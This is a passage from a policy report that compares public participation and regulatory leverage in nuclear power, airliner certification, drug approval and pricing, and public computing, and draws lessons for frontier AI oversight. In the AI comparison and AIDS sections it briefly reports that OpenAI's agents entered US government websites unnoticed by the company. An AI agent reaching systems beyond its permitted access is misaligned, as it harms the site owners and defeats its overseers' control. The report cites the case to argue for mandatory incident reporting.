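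Cohen's 1979 study, *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, examined 116 reactors whose owners applied between 1966 and 1974. Of the 92 cases that finished before 1977, 18% were uncontested and 33% had well-funded intervenors. A full intervention cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and by 1974 many groups were asking for public money to help pay for it.

Groups without lawyers could lose before arguing their case. The Carolina Environmental Study Group, which opposed a Duke Power plant, asked the board to take official notice of scientific articles on radiation. The board could take official notice only of generally accepted facts, so it refused, and the group couldn't present the research it had collected. For another Duke plant, the group listed 223 issues, and the board admitted about a dozen.

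Cohen also recorded how the boards disposed of each kind of issue:

| Kind of issue | Times raised | Decided against intervenors |
|---|---|---|
| Form and content of the environmental review | 25 | 21 |
| Environmental effects, such as warm water | 22 | 14 |
| Safety in normal operation | 24 | 20 |
| Accidents | 18 | 18 |
| Construction quality, evacuation and security | 14 | 14 |

Intervenors lost 87 times out of 103. They won something major only four times, and most of their other successes led to extra monitoring or minor changes. Boards ruled every accident issue outside the scope of the case, usually because it concerned the regulations for all reactors.

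Cohen concluded that intervenors had a negligible effect on the design of the plant under discussion. They had more influence on later plants. For example, repeated interventions over emergency cooling contributed to new rules for all commercial reactors. Staff may also have prepared more carefully when they expected opponents to question them.

### Whether hearings caused delay

The nuclear industry complained that intervenors wasted years. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months for utilities that applied in 1966 to almost 38 months for those that applied in 1970. In a paper for a 2013 commission meeting, NRC lawyers called the hearings "undoubtedly" one reason licensing took longer. They cited research showing that a typical reactor entering the process in 1965 took under six years to reach commercial operation, while a 1970 applicant could expect to take more than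 twelve. But those totals include construction, so they don't show how much of the delay the hearings caused.

Cohen's analysis is more useful because it compares cases by the issues raised and controls for the year of application. Cases in which intervenors raised accidents took about 11 months longer than others, and cases about construction quality and emergency plans took 7 months longer. Procedural disputes, the usual sign of deliberate obstruction, had no clear effect. Some uncontested cases were slow too. The utility behind the Forked River plant in New Jersey waited 37 months for its permit, mainly because the government took 26 months to assemble a licensing board.

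Intervenors thus lost every formal argument about accidents in the cases that took longest. Cohen argues that the regulators were themselves unsure about accidents and spent the extra time discussing them. Intervenors may also have chosen to raise the issue of accidents at plants that already had harder safety problems, in which case they caused less of the delay than the figures suggest. In March 1979 a stuck valve and operators' mistakes melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Regulators had concentrated on breaks in large pipes and paid little attention to small failures of this kind.

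*Comments on NRC Public Participation Process* (2013), a letter from a lawyer who had represented intervenors for more than thirty years, attributes the industry's decline to economics. By the end of 1999 utilities had cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered. The letter argues that hearings on operating licences rarely delayed a reactor, because they usually finished before it was ready. This is compatible with Cohen's findings, which concern the earlier permit required before work on a reactor could start.

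Delay also gave opponents influence that the boards' decisions don't show. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each extra month before a construction permit added about a third of one per cent to the cost of a plant, and other estimates were twice as high. By these estimates, a year's delay added 4–8%. Delaying a cheaper plant would have cost its owner less, so opponents would have had less influence. Utilities at first refused to pay for equipment to cool the hot water they released into rivers, and the AEC said it had no authority to make them. Walker and Wellock report that the companies gave in partly because lawsuits and postponements were costing them more than cooling towers would.

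The Seabrook nuclear plant cost far more than Yankee Rowe and met far more public resistance. Yankee Rowe's owners applied for a permit in 1956 and had an operating licence four years later, without any protest. Seabrook's owners applied in 1973 and did not get an operating licence until 1990, after lawsuits and angry demonstrations. But Seabrook was also much larger, and Americans had grown more suspicious of nuclear power in the meantime.

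State governments had more success than private intervenors. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required an evacuation plan for the area within ten miles of each reactor, but it could not force state officials to help prepare one. New York refused to cooperate over the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island, and eventually got the owner to agree never to run it commercially. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, just across its border. The NRC then changed its rules to accept a plan prepared by the utility alone, and licensed Seabrook.

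The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, a rule proposed in 2026, would shorten cases in which outsiders challenge a license application. In June the NRC also moved its mandatory hearings, which take place even when nobody objects, from near the end of a review to an early stage. Earlier hearings could help the public if staff have not yet made up their minds, but people will have to comment before they can read the finished safety review.

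### Votes in Austria, Sweden and Italy

Three European countries put nuclear power to a national vote.

| Vote | What voters decided | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Whether to allow nuclear power, starting with the Zwentendorf plant | 50.5% against | 64% |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three plans to follow for phasing out nuclear power | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% | 76% |
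| Italy, November 1987 | Whether to repeal three laws that helped nuclear development | 81%, 80% and 72% for repeal | 65% |
| Italy, June 2011 | Whether to repeal provisions for new reactors | 94% for repeal | 55% |

Austria is the clearest case of voters overruling a large investment. Parliament had unanimously ordered the Zwentendorf plant, and its builders had spent the equivalent of €1.4 billion today. It was ready to start when voters rejected it by 30,068 votes out of more than three million. A month later parliament banned nuclear power, and the plant has never produced nuclear electricity. The vote was partly about Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no.

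Swedish voters had less control than the high turnout suggests. All three plans would eventually end nuclear power, so nobody could vote to keep it indefinitely. Dahl saw this danger in letting anyone other than the members set the agenda. Under the first two plans, Sweden would complete and use twelve reactors, while under the third it would close the six already running within ten years. The second plan, which narrowly received the most votes, also included public ownership of large new power plants. Parliament set 2010 as the deadline for closing every reactor, but the referendum was only advisory. By 2010, Sweden had closed just two of the twelve, and that year parliament voted to allow replacements for the rest.

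In a 1987 referendum, Italian voters took away the national government's power to choose a site for a nuclear plant when a region failed to do so, ended payments to towns that accepted plants, and barred the state electricity company from joining nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions was about closing existing reactors, but the vote led the government to shut the last of them by 1990. When a later government planned new reactors, voters blocked them.

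The first Italian vote followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and the second came three months after the Fukushima disaster. A referendum in a calmer year might have turned out differently, though Austria voted before any of the famous accidents. All four votes were better suited to stopping reactors than to making them safer. They did not bind other countries, and Austrians still buy electricity from neighbours that have reactors.

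### France builds without a vote

France shows how little public ownership can do for participation. In March 1974, after the oil crisis, Pierre Messmer's government announced a large programme of reactors for the state electricity company, EDF. The government had relied on a committee of officials, engineers and manufacturers, and parliament did not vote on the plan. EDF built 58 reactors for well over €100 billion in today's money, and they came to supply about 70% of the country's electricity.

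People near each site could comment at a local inquiry, but by then the government had already decided that France needed the programme. Opponents also held protests, and a demonstrator died in clashes with police at Creys-Malville in 1977. At Plogoff, in Brittany, years of protest led François Mitterrand to cancel a plant after he won the presidency in 1981, but his government continued with most of the others.

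The lack of a national debate doesn't prove that most French people opposed the programme. France had little oil or gas of its own, and both the Gaullists and the Communists supported nuclear power. Voters had few chances to choose a government that would have stopped it.

EDF and most of Zwentendorf were state-owned, while private companies built Yankee Rowe and Seabrook. The public had influence where the law let people demand a hearing, enforce a duty in court or cast a vote that politicians would respect, or where protest made a project too damaging politically. Neither the cost of the plants nor their ownership explains why the public had so much more influence in some of these cases than in others.

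### How far the comparison extends to AI

A reactor mainly endangers the region around it, so the people at risk know who they are and can organise, whereas a model can harm people however far they live from the data centre where it was trained. Austrians who voted against Zwentendorf were therefore voting on the danger itself, unlike the Americans who voted against data centres.

Nuclear-style licensing would also be slow. A three-year hearing on a frontier model would end long after open-weight developers had matched that model. Hearings on a developer's safety rules, or on a new computing cluster, might work better because these outlast a single model. Cohen's findings offer some support for this, since intervenors achieved more by changing general rules than by contesting individual plants.

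Both industries have kept important information secret. The government held most of the early nuclear secrets, and Congress could order it to publish the experts' reports. AI companies own their secrets, but a legislature could still require disclosure, as California has begun to do.

Nuclear accidents are hard to miss. About 144,000 people left their homes around Three Mile Island, and one survey soon afterwards found for the first time that more Americans opposed new reactors than favoured them. OpenAI, by contrast, did not notice when its agents got into US government websites. Voters cannot react to an incident they never hear about, so public pressure depends more on mandatory reporting for AI companies than for nuclear power.

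Finally, the early nuclear industry needed government research, fuel and insurance, which gave Congress bargaining power. Frontier developers have raised most of their money privately, but they do want the exemption from state rules that the nuclear industry received. The lawyer's letter of 2013 describes a "grand bargain" in which Congress freed reactors from state and local regulation and limited the industry's liability, and in return gave states and the public the right to challenge every licence. If Congress gave AI companies the federal override of state rules that Leading the Future wants, it could demand a similar right for the public in exchange.

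## Aircraft and medicines: regulation, industry money and public pressure

Airliners and new medicines can also cost billions of dollars to develop, and companies need the US government's approval to sell either. But aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the checking for the aviation regulator, and drug companies pay for much of the review of their own drugs. Even so, both industries have lost important fights in Congress.

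### What an airliner costs

Transport Geography's *Aircraft Development Costs* puts the cost of developing the Boeing 747 of 1970 at $3.7 billion in 2004 dollars and that of the 787, four decades later, at $13.4 billion. According to Leeham News' *The Challenges of Airliner Development*, Boeing expected the 787 to take five years and cost $5.5 billion, but it took nine years and cost four times as much, about $22 billion. Inflation explains only part of the difference between the $13.4 billion and $22 billion figures, and published figures vary in what they count.

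Manufacturers spend nearly all of this money before the first delivery. An older National Academies study found that they often need 10 to 15 years to earn it back. An AI developer has less time, because open-weight models catch up within months.

Only Boeing and Airbus still make the largest long-haul airliners, and Key.Aero's *Commercial Heavies* (2019) describes their newest models as direct competitors. Comac, a Chinese state company, makes a smaller jet and sells it mostly to Chinese airlines. The airliner industry is therefore even more concentrated than frontier AI.

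### How Boeing's employees check Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the arrangement, which works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer collects evidence that its design meets the safety rules.
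2. Employees whom the FAA has authorised to act for it check that evidence. They stay on the company's payroll.
3. The FAA reviews their work, paying most attention to the riskiest parts. It is meant to keep new and safety-critical designs for its own engineers.
4. If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate, and the company can start deliveries.

The FAA has delegated work for more than fifty years. FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) created the present system, which widened the range of delegated tasks and let more companies take part. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. At Boeing, more than 1,000 employees were acting for the FAA, according to a 2024 study cited by Aviacionaldia (2025).

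Delegation makes sense because the FAA has limited staff and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Regulators in other countries delegate too. Delegation can also coexist with a very good safety record. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines operated more than ten million flights a year and had only one passenger death.

### What Congress found about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings from that sensor set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

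The House committee investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. It found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, four months before the aircraft was approved.

Some of the authorised employees kept important information from the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An employee whose job was to represent the FAA agreed. Four employees in that role knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to react when the software activated in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA about it.

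In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of the MCAS software. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the new version.

In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The committee also found cases where FAA managers had overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, and it called the result regulatory capture.

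Democratic staff wrote the report and examined no other manufacturer. They acknowledged that in some cases employees broke no rule by staying silent. The survey does not show how many employees gave in to the pressure. But the most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own documents, and the count of delegated tasks comes from the Transportation Department's inspector general.

High costs probably contributed to the disaster. Designing a new airliner would have cost Boeing far more than updating an old one, and the company was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus. Penalties were also small for a company of Boeing's size. In 2015 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 FAA enforcement cases, while its gross profits over roughly the period of the violations were more than $80 billion. But cost does not explain why the FAA delegated so many tasks, because Congress could have paid for more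 government engineers at a tiny fraction of the price of an airliner.

Boeing's importance did not keep the aircraft flying either. China, the European Union and Canada grounded it first, and the FAA followed three days after the second crash. American airlines could not use it again until late 2020. Relatives of the victims testified to Congress and campaigned for stricter rules, and Congress passed a certification reform law in December 2020. The law led to an independent review of Boeing's safety culture, published in February 2024, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. Since 2022, FAA policy has required manufacturers to investigate any interference with the authorised employees, who may speak to the agency's officials at any time.

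Congress changed the terms of delegation but did not end it. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025 and gave the company back some of its power to certify individual aircraft as they leave the factory (FAA, 2025). The agency said this would free its inspectors to watch the assembly lines.

### The supersonic airliner that Congress stopped

Fifty years earlier, public opposition ended an airliner project that three successive presidents, Boeing and the FAA had backed. President Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic transport in 1963, mainly because Britain and France were building Concorde. The government spent nearly $1 billion on the American project. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent* (1974), describes how the campaign against it grew.

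Supersonic aircraft produce a loud boom along their whole route. In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people filed complaints, and only 73% of the residents polled at the end thought they could learn to live with the noise. In 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist, and John Edsall, a biologist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it from home in the evenings, using only public information. The league grew to about 4,000 members and raised most of the money for the American campaign through appeals that typically brought in about $10,000 each.

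President Nixon commissioned two reviews of the project in 1969. Both were unfavourable, and one, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead anyway, saying he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport". His administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. A congressman forced the release of one, while Garwin's stayed secret until long after the debate. But Garwin testified publicly that the aircraft would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together.

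The issue entered the 1970 election campaign, and support in Congress collapsed:

| Date | Chamber | For funding | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House | 176 | 172 |
| December 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 204 | 215 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 37 | 58 |

The House figure for March 1971 is from the recorded vote; an earlier count the same day was 218 to 204, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reports that the Senate rejected the project despite pressure from the administration, labour and industry. Time's *How the SST Died* says Nixon had telephoned a wavering senator himself. A group of unions and companies spent $350,000 on advertisements for the project, according to an editorial in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

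In May the House reversed itself and approved funds for the supersonic transport, and Nixon congratulated it in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, available from The American Presidency Project. A week later the Senate refused again, removing $85.3 million for the aircraft from a spending bill, as Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54* records.

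The aircraft's high cost helped its opponents. Even the manufacturers could make only a marginal case that it would be profitable, so the project needed public money, and Congress had to vote on that money repeatedly. Frontier AI developers raise their money from investors and customers, so Congress has no budget to cut. Noise contributed to the aircraft's defeat, but Primack and von Hippel, who clearly sympathise with the campaigners, conclude that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had more urgent uses for the money. The vote did not bind other countries, and Concorde went into service in 1976.

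### Why estimates of the cost of a new drug differ

The cost of developing a medicine is harder to establish, because companies rarely publish what they spend on each medicine. Simoens and Huys (2021), in *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, found estimates ranging from $944 million to $2,826 million. Much of the public argument draws on two studies. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, estimated the cost at about $2.6 billion. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine*, put the median near $1 billion.

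| | DiMasi and colleagues | Wouters and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 106, chosen at random | 63 of the 355 approved from 2009 to 2018 |
| Companies | 10 large ones | 47, mostly small or medium-sized |
| Source | Confidential company survey | Published reports to investors |
| Failed drugs | Linked the costs of abandoned compounds to approved ones | Estimated from typical success rates in trials |
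| Yearly cost of capital | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Mean cost | $2.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Median cost | – | $985 million |

The estimates differ partly because they use different kinds of average. The $2.6 billion is a mean, which a few very expensive drugs can raise a great deal, while the figure near $1 billion is a median. The means from the two estimates differ by a factor of two.

Both studies count failures, because a company has to pay for many drugs that never reach patients. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimate that the average successful drug cost $173 million in direct spending, or $516 million with failures included. Final training runs likewise account for only a small part of what AI developers spend on research.

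Both studies also include the cost of capital, which is the return investors give up while they wait for a drug to reach the market:

cost at approval = amount spent × (1 + yearly return)^years before approval

At an annual return of 10.5%, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million, and at 6% it counts as $179 million. DiMasi and colleagues found that companies spent $1.4 billion per approved drug, and the remaining 45% of the study's cost estimate is forgone return. Including forgone return makes sense when judging whether a drug is a good investment, but it overstates the cash a company needs.

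Differences between the samples explain much of the remaining gap. According to a summary of its findings, the 2020 study found public data mainly for drugs that came from smaller companies, treated rare diseases or received accelerated approval. These drugs may be cheaper to test. The 2016 study covered large companies, but it relied on a confidential survey that outsiders cannot check. Love (2016), in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, describes the study's authors as industry consultants.

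*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) is a newer study that uses public accounts and trial records to cover companies of all sizes. It estimates a median cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion for 38 drugs approved in 2019. Leaving out two of the drugs lowers the mean to $950 million. The study uses a lower cost of capital, 8.1%, but raising it to 11% increases the mean for all 38 drugs only to $1.51 billion. These results suggest that $2.6 billion is too high an estimate for a typical drug.

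Drug development is expensive, but many more companies can attempt it than can build an airliner or a frontier model. Mulcahy and colleagues studied 268 developers, but found that the 20 largest ran 81% of the testing, measured by the number of patients and the time they spent in trials.

### Proof before sale, and who pays for the review

American drug companies have had to show that new drugs are safe since 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Since 1962 they have also had to prove that the drugs work. The 1962 law grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on high drug prices, but the industry's allies in Congress removed most of the price measures from the bill. Then the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and Congress passed the safety and efficacy rules within months.

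Companies normally test a drug on animals, then on a small group of people, and finally in larger trials that compare it with a placebo or another treatment. They must give the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff can reanalyse the data. The FDA sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for advice at a public meeting. If the evidence is inadequate, the company cannot sell the drug. METR, by contrast, sees Anthropic's internal data only when Anthropic agrees.

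By the late 1980s, drug reviews often took more than two years, which frustrated both companies and patients. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees to the FDA, which uses the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency commits to review deadlines, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* explains. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, and the current version expires in September 2027.

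The industry group BIO (2026) points out that the fees add to public funding rather than replace it. But public funding has hardly grown. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) reports that the agency's total budget rose from $6.05 billion in 2021 to $7.07 billion in 2026. Money from Congress rose by about 2% and fees by more than 30%, so fees supplied roughly nine-tenths of the increase. These totals include fees for products other than drugs.

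Officials and companies negotiate the deadlines before each renewal, so the companies help draft the terms on which the FDA will review their products. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026), the minutes of a February session on finances, lists eight officials and six industry representatives, but nobody from a patient group. Patients can comment at other stages, and Congress has the final vote.

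Evidence that the fees bias approvals is mixed. A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency gains nothing directly by approving it. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that the typical review of a standard new drug had shortened from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.5% of the drugs approved in the first eight years of the fees, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before. Withdrawals are so rare that this difference could easily be due to chance.

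A 2008 study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to run into serious safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some errors but stood by their conclusion. If the researchers are right, the problem is the deadlines, which would cause the same hurry if taxpayers funded the reviews. American Action Forum's *Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*, which credits user fees with faster and more predictable decisions, also lists deadline pressure among the risks.

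An AI regulator could charge fees too, and frontier developers could easily afford them. To protect the regulator's independence, Congress could set the fees and deadlines without first negotiating them with the companies.

### How AIDS activists changed drug trials

Patients gained a role in drug research during the AIDS epidemic, when the usual process was too slow for people who expected to die within a year or two. The first AIDS drug, AZT, was approved in March 1987 and cost up to $10,000 a year. That same month, activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power.

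In October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and police arrested about 175 of them. The protesters objected to trials that gave dying people a placebo, barred them from taking other medicines or excluded women and drug users. They also wanted people who could not join a trial to receive promising drugs.

Officials accepted much of this. In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, endorsed a "parallel track" that gave patients experimental drugs outside the trials. Thousands of people received the drug ddI this way before its approval in 1991. Activists also won seats on the committees that planned the government's AIDS trials. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which let it judge a drug for a serious disease by an early sign, such as a blood count, while the company kept studying whether patients lived longer.

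The sociologist Steven Epstein explains in *Impure Science* (1996) why scientists listened to AIDS activists. The activists taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers as near equals. Researchers also needed their cooperation, because a trial fails if patients refuse to enrol or secretly share their pills. Neither source of influence required money on the industry's scale.

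Participation did not always lead to better decisions. A large European trial found in 1993 that taking AZT early brought no lasting benefit, even though it improved patients' blood counts. Some activists then asked the FDA to require stronger evidence before approving new drugs, while others still wanted the fastest possible access. The activists on committees were mostly educated white men, and women and poorer patients complained that their needs came second.

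AI developers do not depend on any small group of users in this way. If a thousand people stopped using a chatbot, its developer would hardly notice. Employees are harder to replace than users. Expertise can also still give outsiders influence, as it did for the researchers who discovered that OpenAI's agents had entered government websites.

### How Medicare won the power to negotiate

Drug companies were more successful at protecting their prices. A 2003 law expanded Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, to cover most prescriptions, but barred the government from negotiating what it paid for them. American prices for brand-name drugs are more than twice those in other countries, according to Mulcahy and colleagues.

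Polls regularly found that more than four in five Americans wanted Medicare to negotiate drug prices. The industry warned that lower prices would be catastrophic for research. This argument relies on investment, much as the structural power of AI companies does. The industry also spent more than $350 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than any other industry. Congress approved negotiation that August as part of the Inflation Reduction Act. Every Republican voted against the act, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a tie in the Senate. Democrats used a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority, so opponents could not block the bill with a filibuster.

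The drug companies failed to stop Medicare from negotiating prices, but they won concessions. A bill that the House passed in 2019 would have let the government negotiate the prices of up to 250 drugs a year and made those prices available to private insurers. The 2022 law applied only to Medicare and began with ten drugs, all of which had been on sale for years without a generic competitor. In 2025 Congress exempted more medicines for rare diseases. California's and New York's AI laws also passed only in a weaker form.

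Congress passed the law despite the industry's warning, and the first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026. The Congressional Budget Office had projected that the law would reduce the number of new drugs by only 1% over 30 years, but it will take many years to learn whether that was right. The government also had unusual leverage as a very large buyer. A company that refuses to negotiate faces a heavy tax unless it withdraws its drugs from Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

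### Nuclear power, aircraft, medicines and AI compared

The table describes the United States as of December 2026.

| | Nuclear power | Large airliners | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Upfront cost** | $35 billion for the two newest reactors | $13 billion or more per new design, in 2004 dollars | About $1.3 billion per approved drug on average, with failures and cost of capital | About $1 billion for a large final run, several times that for research; $38 billion per gigawatt of data centre |
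| **Number of firms** | A few reactor suppliers, many utilities | Two | Hundreds, but 20 do most of the testing | At most five |
| **Approval before sale or use** | Yes | Yes, with much of the checking delegated | Yes | No |
| **Public funding** | Research, fuel and insurance | Research and military contracts | Basic research, and purchases through Medicare | Mostly private, with state tax breaks |
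| **Liability** | Limited by law | Ordinary lawsuits | Ordinary lawsuits, with a separate scheme for vaccines | Few court decisions so far |
| **Channels for the public** | Licensing hearings, courts, state governments | Congress, comments on general rules | Public advisory meetings, patients on research committees, Congress | Elections, state laws, local votes on data centres |

Public participation does not track cost. The Seabrook nuclear plant and the Boeing 787 each cost well over $10 billion, but people near Seabrook could contest its licence, while passengers had no comparable hearing on the 787. The number of firms may matter more, since the public has the fewest formal channels in the large-airliner industry, which has only two makers. However, four industries are too few to establish a pattern, and aircraft, unlike reactors, have no fixed neighbours.

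The most important difference for AI is that a frontier developer does not need a regulator's approval to release a model in the United States. A drug company has to give the FDA its data to get approval, and the public can demand a part in that decision. Congress filled this gap in the law for medicines and aircraft without waiting for them to become cheap.

Public money also gives Congress leverage. Congress stopped the supersonic airliner by refusing to pay for it and lowered drug prices by using Medicare's power as a buyer. It has less of both kinds of leverage over frontier AI. The power to approve or reject AI systems would not make up for that if the regulator lacked its own experts. The FAA had full authority to reject the 737 MAX, but it left most of the checking to Boeing.

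## Public computing, public models and public ownership

Several proposals would give governments more financial influence over frontier AI. Governments would buy computing power, train models, tax AI companies or hold shares in them. Public money does not always bring public control, as France's state-owned reactors showed, so the control governments gain would depend largely on the terms attached to the money.

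### Public compute in the United States

Public compute is computing capacity that governments fund and allocate for public purposes. The main American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), gives researchers and teachers access to other organisations' chips, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is making it permanent.

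The permanent version of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource has little money of its own. NSF is giving the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre, but Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* explains that the grant covers coordination and not hardware. Federal agencies, universities and private partners provide the computing. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Academics may therefore depend on the companies whose claims they want to test, and those companies could stop contributing.

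NSF also pays for machines. *Opening The Future of Science* (TACC, 2026) puts the investment in Horizon, the Texas Advanced Computing Center's new supercomputer, at over $400 million. Horizon's 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips are already running, and UT Austin (2025) describes its total of more than 5,000 chips as the most AI computing power in academia. If a Blackwell chip is two and a half times as fast as an H100, the 4,000 Blackwell chips would need more than five years for a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation, even with no other users. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that another $100 million will go to regional computing hubs, starting with ten.

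All of this depends on yearly budgets. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026 after the White House asked for $3.9 billion, and the White House requested about $4 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Even the larger sum, which has to cover every science, is less than a quarter of the $38 billion up-front cost of one gigawatt of data-centre capacity. A Senate bill would write NAIRR into law, according to Congress Docket's summary. That would make NAIRR harder to abolish but would not guarantee its funding.

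### Europe's AI Factories and gigafactories

The European Union spends more. It buys supercomputers with participating countries through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which oversees 19 AI Factories. These offer computing and free support to start-ups and small companies, and the largest has about 25,000 advanced chips. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) announced a July 2026 call for bids to build up to seven much larger AI gigafactories. The Council of the EU describes a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 chips.

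Private companies will pay most of the cost. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), from a think tank that favours public digital infrastructure, sets out how the funding works:

1. A consortium raises the money and builds the gigafactory.
2. The EU commits in advance to buying computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match it.
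3. Public authorities receive a guaranteed share of the computing time.
4. The operator sells the rest to customers anywhere in the world.

Four smaller projects could each receive €100 million from the EU and then €400 million more, according to Agence Europe. w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* reports that three larger ones could each receive €200 million and then €800 million. The total would be €5 billion, but the EU has committed only the first €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on a budget it has not yet adopted.

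The Commission expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. At about $1.15 to the euro, all seven would cost at least $32–40 billion. At Epoch AI's price, that would buy roughly one gigawatt of capacity, about half of what OpenAI was already using at the end of 2025.

The public's share of control is even smaller. Open Future points out that an American hyperscaler could be a gigafactory's main customer, and that its services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Bidders that rely on a few big customers must plan to find others over time, but the EU could still end up helping to finance data centres for the companies it wanted to depend on less. Marciniak warns more generally that public guarantees can leave households with the losses from AI investment while companies keep the gains.

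Elected representatives had a limited role in designing the scheme. According to the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), national governments adopted the regulation through the Council and only had to consult the Parliament. Members of the Parliament supported it by 604 votes to 37, so a binding vote would probably have had the same result.

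The process has also been slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, the month OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December, Abilene had an estimated 100,000 chips and the Commission had not yet asked for bids. The Commission later moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December 2026 because nobody had bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence about demand, since bidders still had three weeks left. Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced a joint bid in mid-November, as Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.

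### Britain, California and the price of a gigawatt

Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million. In 2025 the government promised £1 billion to expand its research computing twentyfold by 2030. Less than a year earlier it had cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by the previous government, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it later revived. Research groups can hardly plan around a machine whose funding is cancelled and restored as the public finances change.

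California's CalCompute exists only as a plan. SB 53, the state's transparency act, calls for a consortium to design a public computing cluster and report to the legislature by January 2027, but it provides no money for chips.

The table compares these programmes with the up-front cost of one gigawatt. The percentages are rough because the totals cover different things.

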